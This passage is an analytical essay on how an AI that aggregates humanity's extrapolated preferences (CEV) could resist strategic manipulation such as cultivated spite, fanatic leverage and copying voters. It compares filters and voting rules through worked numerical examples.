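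Ignoring suspect preferences can also leave everyone worse off. In an example from Vallentyne's *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (1991), Robert chooses music for himself and Maria. Disco gives each of them 60 units. Opera gives Robert 60 for the music and another 60 because Maria dislikes it, while she gets nothing. The totals tie at 120, but only because of Robert's spite. In a second version, Maria also has a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to opera, which makes opera worth 70 to her. Both now prefer opera, but a filter that removes spite and meddling still picks disco, by 120 to 60.

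Vallentyne would first find the result without the suspect preferences, then let those preferences change it only if the change left nobody worse off according to their own full preferences. This rule allows opera in the second version and forbids it in the first. Among billions of people, somebody would nearly always object to a change, so the AI would usually keep the result that excludes the suspect preferences.

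Vallentyne also admits that there may be no fact about what someone's preferences would be without the suspect parts. Robert might love opera partly because it annoys people, and the AI would have to decide how much of that love to keep.

### Letting people veto wishes about themselves

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* would let the person whom a preference concerns decide whether the AI takes it into account. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone in the extrapolation base.

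This removes the fanatics' leverage, which came from the heretics' fear that the AI might draw a fanatic's ballot. The heretics don't approve of the fanatics' wish to punish them, and few people would call that wish concern for the heretics. A fanatic's delegate would therefore have to vote for something else the fanatic wants, such as all the land. If fanatics are 1% of the population and would leave everyone else with nothing if they won, the random-dictator baseline is worth 0.99 to the others instead of −0.01. The fanatics can then demand at most 1% of the future, the same as any harmless group of their size.

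The approval clause also gives sensible results for Robert and Maria. When opera leaves Maria with nothing, she has good reason to refuse to let Robert's spite count. When opera raises her from 60 to 70, she can let his spite count, and he can let her meddling count.

Cederborg says the rule would work under almost any common-sense reading of its terms. That is probably true for open hatred, but a faction trying to get around the rule would choose less obvious cases. An inquisitor might sincerely believe that sinners benefit from suffering for their sins. If he believes this because he expects pain now to save people from worse pain after death, extrapolation can correct his mistake. But if he thinks atonement is part of a good life, there may be no mistake to correct, and his wish to punish Steve would be a form of concern. A sect could therefore teach its children to pity unbelievers instead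 of hating them, and still demand the same punishments.

Designers could close this gap by letting Steve's extrapolated self decide what counts as his well-being. The first clause would then add little to the second, and the result would depend on his approval, which people can also cultivate. A caste that wanted servants could raise other people's children to approve of being servants. Because the servants approved, the AI would count the masters' wishes about them.

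Some harmful wishes aren't about anybody. Arbital's definition of spoilers includes people whose plans merely happen to be terrible for everyone else. Suppose 1% of people want a deafening hymn to fill the universe because they find it beautiful. If living with the hymn would be 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the people who want it have the same leverage that the fanatics lost.

If the AI treated a preference as being about everyone it affects, Miriam's wish for an empty Moon would be about the builders, and their wish for a city would be about her. Neither side approves of the other's wish, so the AI would ignore both and have nothing left to base a decision on.

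Preferences about groups raise the same difficulty. A man who wants a certain nation to die out may have no wish about any particular member of it. To protect the members, the AI would have to treat his wish as being about each of them. By the same reasoning, a wish that nobody own more than ten times as much as anybody else is about each person, and the richest people could refuse to let it count against them. A veto over wishes about oneself therefore tends to protect whatever people already have.

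People who don't exist yet are harder still to protect. In Cederborg's example, the rule blocks the lesser punishment, the torment of newly created minds, because that punishment is meant to hurt the heretics. But the rule as stated doesn't protect such minds from someone who simply enjoys their suffering, because they are not in the extrapolation base. Heretics who cared about those minds would again make concessions to prevent their suffering. Designers could extend the rule to anyone the AI might create, but then whoever designed a mind could make it approve of its own mistreatment.

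### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg uses the rule to support a broader claim, not as a complete design. He claims that no AI that simply does what a group wants can give individuals this kind of protection. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* supports this with the example of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and they all feel equally strongly. The AI could change him without any side effects. Nobody has views about personal autonomy, and everybody, including Dave, agrees that the group's will is to change him.

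An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him real influence over wishes that concern him will leave him alone, so Cederborg concludes that the two designs are incompatible. He compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. If the man wants to move his mind to a computer and leave his body behind, all his cells will die, but that doesn't mean the AI misread what he wanted.

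The argument is valid, but it depends on a strict definition of a group's will. If the AI uses Nash's rule and the baseline is life without the AI, the rule forbids changing Dave, because that would leave him worse off than the baseline by his own standards. The rule takes all its information from the group, and many people would say it respects the group's wishes. But by Cederborg's definition, an AI that follows it is not doing what the group wants, because it leaves Dave alone. His claim therefore rules out fewer designs than it first seems to, and people might call some of the designs it allows group decisions.

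Real people do have views about autonomy, so a group might choose to protect Dave. But a majority that stopped caring about autonomy would withdraw the protection, and a movement that wanted to change people like Dave could try to create such a majority. To prevent this, designers would have to build in the protection from the start and keep it in place regardless of what the group later wanted.

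### Letting contributors check the result

Arbital describes another kind of filter, which applies only if an unfiltered attempt turns out badly. Yudkowsky worries that 90% of extrapolated humanity might be happy to own artificial people as slaves, and that the AI's builders might be among the horrified 10%. The builders could look at the result before letting the AI act on it, but they would then be tempted to replace it with their own wishes. He therefore gives the check to their extrapolated selves:

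1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can accept or reject the first result but can't amend it. If they accept it, the AI acts on it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again and drops the parts of people that would ignore others' volitions and welfare if they had unchecked power. The result is called Fallback-CEV.
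4. The contributors vote again. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely and the designers think again.

Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the third step. Someone who would ignore everyone else if he had the power has no grounds to complain when the people who have it ignore that part of him.

At each stage, the AI deletes any concern that the extrapolated people have about the coming vote. Suppose the 90% value a world with slavery at 10, a world where slaves get one day off a week at 9, and the fallback at 0. The contributors would reject the first world but barely tolerate the second. If the 90% knew about the vote, they would avoid the filter by asking for the second world. The contributors would then have influenced the details of the result, although the vote was supposed to allow only a yes or a no. With the concern deleted, the 90% would ask for the first world, as they would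 if there were no vote, and the contributors could reject it.

The AI also removes the contributors' tactical reasons for rejecting the first result. If they valued that result at 6 and expected the fallback to be worth 8, they would otherwise have a reason to reject it even though it was decent. The AI asks them only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

These deletions prevent tactics during the extrapolation, but they don't undo what people did beforehand. A family that hoped to own slaves could raise its children to care sincerely, but only a little, about their slaves' comfort. Even if the AI deleted all thought of the vote from the children's minds, it would still find that concern. If any real concern for others is enough to pass the third step, the children would keep their full influence. A hermit who cares about no one else and would use unlimited power to be left alone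 might lose his influence.

### Buying a bigger vote

Weighting contributors by their contributions lets people buy influence. If the AI counted money and the project cost $100 billion, anyone who paid $51 billion would have most of the weight. Arbital suggests also considering how much contributors could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done.

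That last measure would favor people of modest means who gave much of what they had, but a sect could exploit it. Suppose a hundred people each give $1 billion out of fortunes of $100 billion. Each has given 1%, so their combined weight is 1. If a thousand members of the sect each give their entire savings of $10,000, their combined weight is 1,000, although they have given only $10 million in total. Giving every contributor an equal vote would be no safer, because a faction could sign up a million members to contribute a dollar each.

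The buyers would gain only the power to reject a result, and they could use it only if they found the result truly intolerable, because the AI would ignore tactical reasons. If Miriam's fellow believers found building on the Moon intolerable and held most of the weight, they could reject both results whenever either one allowed such building. The AI would then shut down, and the designers would have to propose something the believers could accept. The procedure therefore rewards contributors who sincerely find more things intolerable, much as some bargaining rules rewarded monks who became harder to satisfy.

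Yudkowsky's defence is that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built. That is a reason to give contributors a veto, but it doesn't explain why larger donors should have more veto power.

### Reading values from an earlier date

None of these filters would catch Ben, who made himself dislike chocolate but wished nobody harm. The AI could instead use the tastes he had in the autumn. More generally, it could use everyone's values as they were on a date before anybody knew the rule, since nobody can go back and cultivate a preference. A past cut-off date for people would likewise remove the reward for making copies.

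A suitable date would be hard to find. Yudkowsky published his weights in 2004, and a parent could have guessed even earlier that a future AI might favor strong convictions. If the date were in 2003, the AI would have no values to read for people now in their teens. For everyone else, it would have to reconstruct old values from memories and records. A forged diary might then change the result, especially if the forger had died and the AI could no longer read his mind.

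If the AI starts from the values people held at an earlier date, such as 2003, extrapolation could recover some of the honest changes since then. Suppose a man despised foreigners in 2003 and lost the prejudice after working with them. If the AI gave his 2003 self the facts he learned from them, he would probably lose it again. A woman who found her faith while nursing her dying husband is a harder case. No argument persuaded her, so extrapolating her earlier self might never lead the AI to that faith. It wouldn't lead to the faith of someone who converted to gain influence either. Using old values would therefore remove both conversions, although only one was strategic. It would also preserve the values that parents, churches and governments had taught people before that date.

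### Judging values by their origin

The AI could instead read people's present values and give less weight to those with a suspicious history. Vallentyne mentions such a standard, under which an extreme sensitivity would count if someone was born with it but not if they had deliberately developed it. An AI that could read memories might easily apply this to Ben, since he would remember why he ate so much bad chocolate.

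Miriam never chose her faith, so a test of her own motives would clear her. A test of her parents' motives would count against her, but it could treat very similar people differently. Suppose her best friend holds the same faith just as strongly, but the friend's parents had never heard of CEV. Miriam would lose influence and her friend would not, only because Miriam's parents had read about CEV. Rivals could also exploit the test by persuading parents in her faith that a devout child would count for more with the AI, which could make a whole generation's beliefs look suspicious.

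A more careful test would remove only the part of a value that the rule had caused. The AI would estimate how much Miriam would care about the Moon if nobody had expected the AI to combine people's values. Her parents were believers, so perhaps she would be almost as devout, and the AI would give her only slightly less weight. But it would have to simulate a different childhood for her, and many such childhoods would be equally plausible, including some in which she might have lost her faith at fifteen.

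Sincere converts are a problem for this test too. Suppose a man joins Miriam's faith so that the AI will give him more weight, then spends ten years among believers. By then he has forgotten about the AI and would keep his faith even if that meant losing all his influence. He would never have met these people without his original scheme, so the test would remove his faith completely. The AI could ask his extrapolated self whether the faith should count, but he would say yes, as Miriam would. The designers would have to accept his answer or overrule a conviction he holds as sincerely as anyone else in the congregation.

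Judging values by their origin would be easiest with digital minds, because a developer may have recorded why it gave a mind a particular value. But if a developer wrote that it gave a mind a passion for an empty Moon in order to sway the AI, excluding that passion would make the mind lose its influence over what it cared about most because of its developer's notes. Other developers would also learn not to record their motives.

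## Which rule resists which strategy?

Every filter on suspect values lets some strategies through, so the designers still need a combining rule that resists those strategies. A small example shows how the main rules compare.

Ten people must decide what to build on an island. Six want a hotel, three want a library, and Nora wants a fort. An architect also offers a mixed building, with fewer bedrooms, a reading room and a small tower. An empty island is worth 0 to everybody, and the ten rate the plans like this:

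| | Hotel (H) | Mixed (M) | Library (L) | Fort (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Nora | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The hotel wins under majority vote, beating the mixed building 6 to 4, the library 6 to 3 and the fort 6 to 1.

Everyone's ratings already run from 0 to 1, so a range-normalised sum just adds them. The mixed building gets 9 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 6.8, ahead of the hotel with 6, the library with 3 and the fort with 1.

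Nash's rule, with the empty island as its baseline, also picks the mixed building. Since the AI may use lotteries, we need to check that no lottery has a higher product. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves an inequality that gives a quick test. For each alternative, we divide what it is worth to each person by what that person gets from the mixed building, and add up the ten results. If the total is above ten, moving some probability to that alternative would raise the product. The hotel scores 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6, the library 4.3 and the fort 2, so no lottery has a higher product than the mixed building.

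A random ballot gives the hotel a 60% chance, the library 30% and the fort 10%. This lottery is worth 0.6 to each of the six, 0.3 to each of the three and 0.1 to Nora, so all ten would rather have the mixed building.

If the ten bargain from that lottery as their baseline, the six gain only 0.1 from the mixed building, and they can hold out for more. Nash's rule then gives a 77% chance of the mixed building and a 23% chance of the hotel.

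The table shows the effect of three changes, each made on its own. In the first, Nora stops seeing any value in the mixed building. In the second, she comes to want guns on her fort, which would make it worth −20 to everyone else. In the third, the three library-lovers make copies of themselves.

| Rule | At first | Nora rejects M | Guns on the fort | The three make copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
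| Majority vote | H | H | H | L wins at 8 members |
| Range-normalised sum | M | M | M, or an unarmed fort if that is an option | L wins at 16 |
| Nash's rule, empty-island baseline | M | 90% M, 10% F | M | L gets a chance from 17 |
| Nash's rule, random-dictator baseline | 77% M, 23% H | 60% M, 28% H, 12% F | M, but the others would accept an unarmed fort | L gets a chance from 9 |
| Random ballot | 60% H, 30% L, 10% F | No change | Same chances, now with guns | L's chance rises with every copy |

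### Rejecting the compromise

Nora's change of taste doesn't affect the vote, because the hotel was already winning. The mixed building's total under the sum falls to 6.3, which is still more than 6. The random ballot uses only her first choice, which is still the fort.

Nash's rule does respond, because the mixed building would now leave Nora with nothing and make the product zero. If the fort gets probability p and the mixed building gets the rest, the product is proportional to p(1 − p)<sup>9</sup>, which is largest when p is 1/10. By her old tastes, Nora's expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. A smaller change in her tastes would have gained her nothing if she still valued the mixed building at 0.1 or more, because the fort would then get no chance.

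The three library-lovers would lose by copying her. If all three rejected the mixed building, Nash's rule would give 37% to the hotel, 33% to the mixed building and 30% to the library. By their old tastes, that is worth 0.53 to each of them instead of 0.7.

Aziz and colleagues prove that if nobody rates anything below zero, no one can more than double their own satisfaction under Nash's rule by submitting different preferences, and no group can more than double the satisfaction of every member. In their simulations, somebody could nearly always gain, but only a little.

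The condition about zero matters a great deal. Suppose Nora comes to feel that anything except her fort would be worse than an empty island, and rates the other three plans at −1. Nash's rule must then leave her better off than an empty island would, so the fort's chance rises to 55%. Judged by her old tastes, the outcome's value to her rises from 0.5 to 0.775.

Nora failed to game the sum, but two hotel-lovers could succeed together. If two of the six stopped valuing the mixed building, its total would fall from 6.8 to 5.4 and the hotel would win. By their old tastes, each of the two would get 1 instead of 0.7.

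### Putting guns on the fort

The guns don't change the vote, since nine people already ranked the fort last or tied for last. Under the random ballot, the fort still has a 10% chance of winning, but the lottery is now worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 to each of the six and −1.7 to each of the three.

Those figures are also the new random-dictator baseline. Before the change, the nine would have refused a fort without guns, which is worth 0 to them, because they expected 0.6 or 0.3 if talks failed. Now they would accept it. If Nora values the unarmed fort at 0.9, she can ask for the whole island in return for leaving out the guns.

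Nora might not get the unarmed fort, because the nine would also prefer the mixed building to the lottery. With the guns at −20, Nash's rule still picks the mixed building, though this is better for Nora than the 23% chance of the hotel she faced before. The rule gives the unarmed fort some chance once the guns are worse than about −61, and picks it for certain at about −131. Someone free to design the guns can make them that bad.

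With the empty island as the baseline, the guns gain Nora nothing, because the nine no longer fear what happens if talks fail. The guns can even leave her worse off. Suppose she cares only about an armed fort. Nash's rule gives it a chance of about a third of 1%, compared with 10% for the harmless fort she wanted before. The nine are left with 0.63 each in both cases, a tenth less than they had, so the more the fort would hurt them, the smaller its chance.

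The sum passes this test only because the list has no unarmed fort. Once an armed fort is on the list, each of the nine has a range of 21, from −20 to 1, and the AI divides all their preferences by 21. Replacing the mixed building with an unarmed fort then lowers the nine's total by only 9 × 0.7/21 = 0.3, while Nora gains 0.4, so the AI builds the unarmed fort.

### Making copies

If the library group grows to n members, the population is n + 7. With six library-lovers, the mixed building wins the vote, because they and Nora can outvote the hotel's six supporters. With eight, the library-lovers are a majority of the fifteen and get the library.

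Under the sum, the library scores n and the mixed building scores 0.7n + 4.7, so the library first scores higher at 16 members, by 16 to 15.9. Under Nash's rule, the test above gives the library a chance once n/0.7 exceeds n + 7, which first happens at 17 members. Its chance is 3% with 17 members and 59% with 50.

These two rules resist copying for longer because the copies also like the mixed building. Each new member adds 1 to the library's total but also 0.7 to the mixed building's. The random ballot ignores that second preference, so the library's chance with n members is n/(n + 7), which is 30% at the start, 53% with eight members and 71% with seventeen.

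Under the random-dictator baseline, each copy also improves what the library-lovers would get if talks failed. One copy cuts the hotel's chance from 23% to 5%, and a second cuts it to zero. With nine or more members, the group expects enough from the random-dictator lottery to demand some chance of the library itself.

If the copies had to share the original three votes, none of these results would change, whichever rule the AI used.

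### Resistances that conflict

The vote gives a spoiler in Nora's position no leverage, but the three people who only want a library get nothing. The random ballot gives those three a 30% chance of getting their library, but Nora has a 10% chance of getting her armed fort. Dropping the imaginary draw from the moral parliament posed the same dilemma.

Nash's rule avoids much of this dilemma if the baseline is the empty island. If Nora wants only a fort, the rule gives her a 10% chance of getting a harmless one and almost no chance of getting a dangerous one. But she could raise her chance of a harmless fort to 55% by learning to dread every other plan. The designers could bring it back down to 10% by having the AI count anything worse than an empty island as 0. The AI would then also count the nine people's −20 for an armed fort as 0, so if Nora wanted only an armed fort, she would have a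 10% chance of getting it instead of a third of 1%. To disregard Nora's dread but still respond to the nine people's fear, the AI would have to judge which fears people had cultivated.

Brandl and others proved another conflict, which Aziz and colleagues take as their starting point. It arises when people either like or dislike each option and must divide a budget, or a probability, among the options. No strategyproof rule can both guarantee everyone at least something they like and avoid waste, meaning results that could be improved for some people without making anyone worse off. Each rule in the table lacks one of these three properties. The vote leaves four people with nothing. The random ballot is wasteful, because all ten prefer the mixed building. Nash's rule gives everyone something and wastes nothing, so people can sometimes gain by changing their preferences.

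Nash's rule may also be about as hard to game as any rule that guarantees groups satisfaction in proportion to their size. Under this guarantee, if the members of a group all like some option, their average satisfaction is at least the group's share of the population, so a tenth of the population would be at least 10% satisfied on average. Aziz and colleagues show that under every rule with this guarantee, some people could come arbitrarily close to doubling their satisfaction by gaming it, so no such rule can have a lower limit than Nash's.

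Resistance to copying conflicts with giving a plan more weight when more people support it. By Bonifacio and Fioravanti's argument, the hotel's six supporters would count as one. The ten disagree about every pair of plans, so Conitzer's rule would give each plan, including the fort with guns, a 25% chance.

### Combining rules

Designers could combine several rules to try to keep the strengths of each. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe AI systems that maximize total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI responses. Ordinary RLHF, a random ballot and maximizing total welfare without a floor each left some people worse off than if the AI had chosen its answers at random. A floor prevented that, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because meeting a few people's floors greatly reduced the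 total.

One suggested floor is whatever a random ballot would give each person. On the island, this changes nothing at first, because everyone already prefers the mixed building to the ballot. But if Nora rejects the mixed building, the AI can only meet her floor of 0.1 by giving the fort a 10% chance, so she gains from a change of taste that had no effect under the plain sum. If all she wants is an armed fort, the AI must take a 10% risk of building one. Setting everyone's floor at the value of an empty island would avoid both problems, but would guarantee Nora nothing better than that.

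In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study the conditional utilitarian rule, a cross between a vote and a random ballot. Each person controls an equal share of the probability, and the rule gives that share to the most widely liked of the options that person likes. If "liking" a plan means rating it at 0.5 or more, all ten people like the mixed building, so it gets all the probability. The rule is strategyproof, and it guarantees like-minded groups influence in proportion to their size.

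However, it is strategyproof only for people who like all their acceptable options equally. Nora likes the fort twice as much as the mixed building. If she comes to like only the fort, the fort gets a 10% chance, and she gains 0.05, the same as under Nash's rule. One of the six could gain 0.03 by coming to like only the hotel. If all ten narrowed their tastes like this, the rule would become the random ballot, which all of them like less than the mixed building.

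To guard against copies, designers could require more than a bare majority to change the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports that this can keep fake voters from forcing a change, as long as they are less than a third of the electorate. If a share s of the voters are fake, a change that only half of the genuine voters want could get s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2 of the votes, so the threshold must be higher than that. But the genuine voters have only 1 − s of the votes, so they can pass a change on their own only if 1 − s exceeds (1 + s)/2, which requires s to be below one-third.

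*Safe Voting* (2020) calls the two aims safety (fake voters can't drag society somewhere dangerous) and liveness (genuine voters can still change things). On the island, the library-lovers reach the limit at eight members, when five of the fifteen voters are copies. A plan then needs more than ten votes to pass, so the ten original people can no longer pass one that the copies oppose, even if all ten agree.

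A two-thirds threshold set in advance would have the useful side effect of blocking the hotel, which gets six votes out of ten, while passing the mixed building, which everybody prefers to an empty island. But such a threshold favors anyone who is happy with the status quo, and it treats sincere copies as impostors.

### Lowering the stakes

Nora gained from rejecting the mixed building because she liked it only half as much as her fort. If the architect improved it until all ten rated it at 0.9, the same trick would gain her 0.01 instead of 0.05. The library-lovers would need 64 members to change the result under either the sum or Nash's rule, instead of 16 or 17. The vote and the random ballot still wouldn't pick the mixed building, though the six would have less reason to insist on their hotel.

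Shulman and Bostrom's split is a compromise of this kind. It gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Humans might be over 90% satisfied with it, and someone who wants the greatest total well-being would consider it about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything.

If a coin toss decided which side got everything, each side's prospects would be worth 0.5 on its own scale. The split is worth about 0.9 to humans and 0.9999 to the digital minds. Once it is in place, humans could gain at most another 0.1 by changing their values or their numbers, and the digital minds at most 0.0001, which is too little to persuade many parents to teach their children to hate.

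Such a split works only for people who want resources for themselves and can be nearly satisfied with a small share. Miriam wants nobody to build on the Moon, and owning 0.01% of the universe wouldn't give her that. The split doesn't satisfy fanatics, because they care about what happens in everyone else's share.

Shulman and Bostrom would add measures that make it harder to produce extreme suffering efficiently, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. Such measures would weaken spoilers under any baseline that depends on fear. If no building on the island could be worse than −2 for anybody, the random-dictator baseline would be worth 0.4 to the six and 0.1 to the three, so they would refuse to let Nora have the island to herself.

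The split also has to last. Digital minds that greatly outnumbered humans could take the remaining 0.01%, and would have little to lose if nobody could resist them. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* similarly argues that strong parties in any negotiation compare the deal with what they could get by force.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and to pass that wish on to the minds they design, which would mean cultivated preferences on an enormous scale. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer someone's consent before they exist, but point out that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. A faction with the same tools could build a majority that wanted to end the split.
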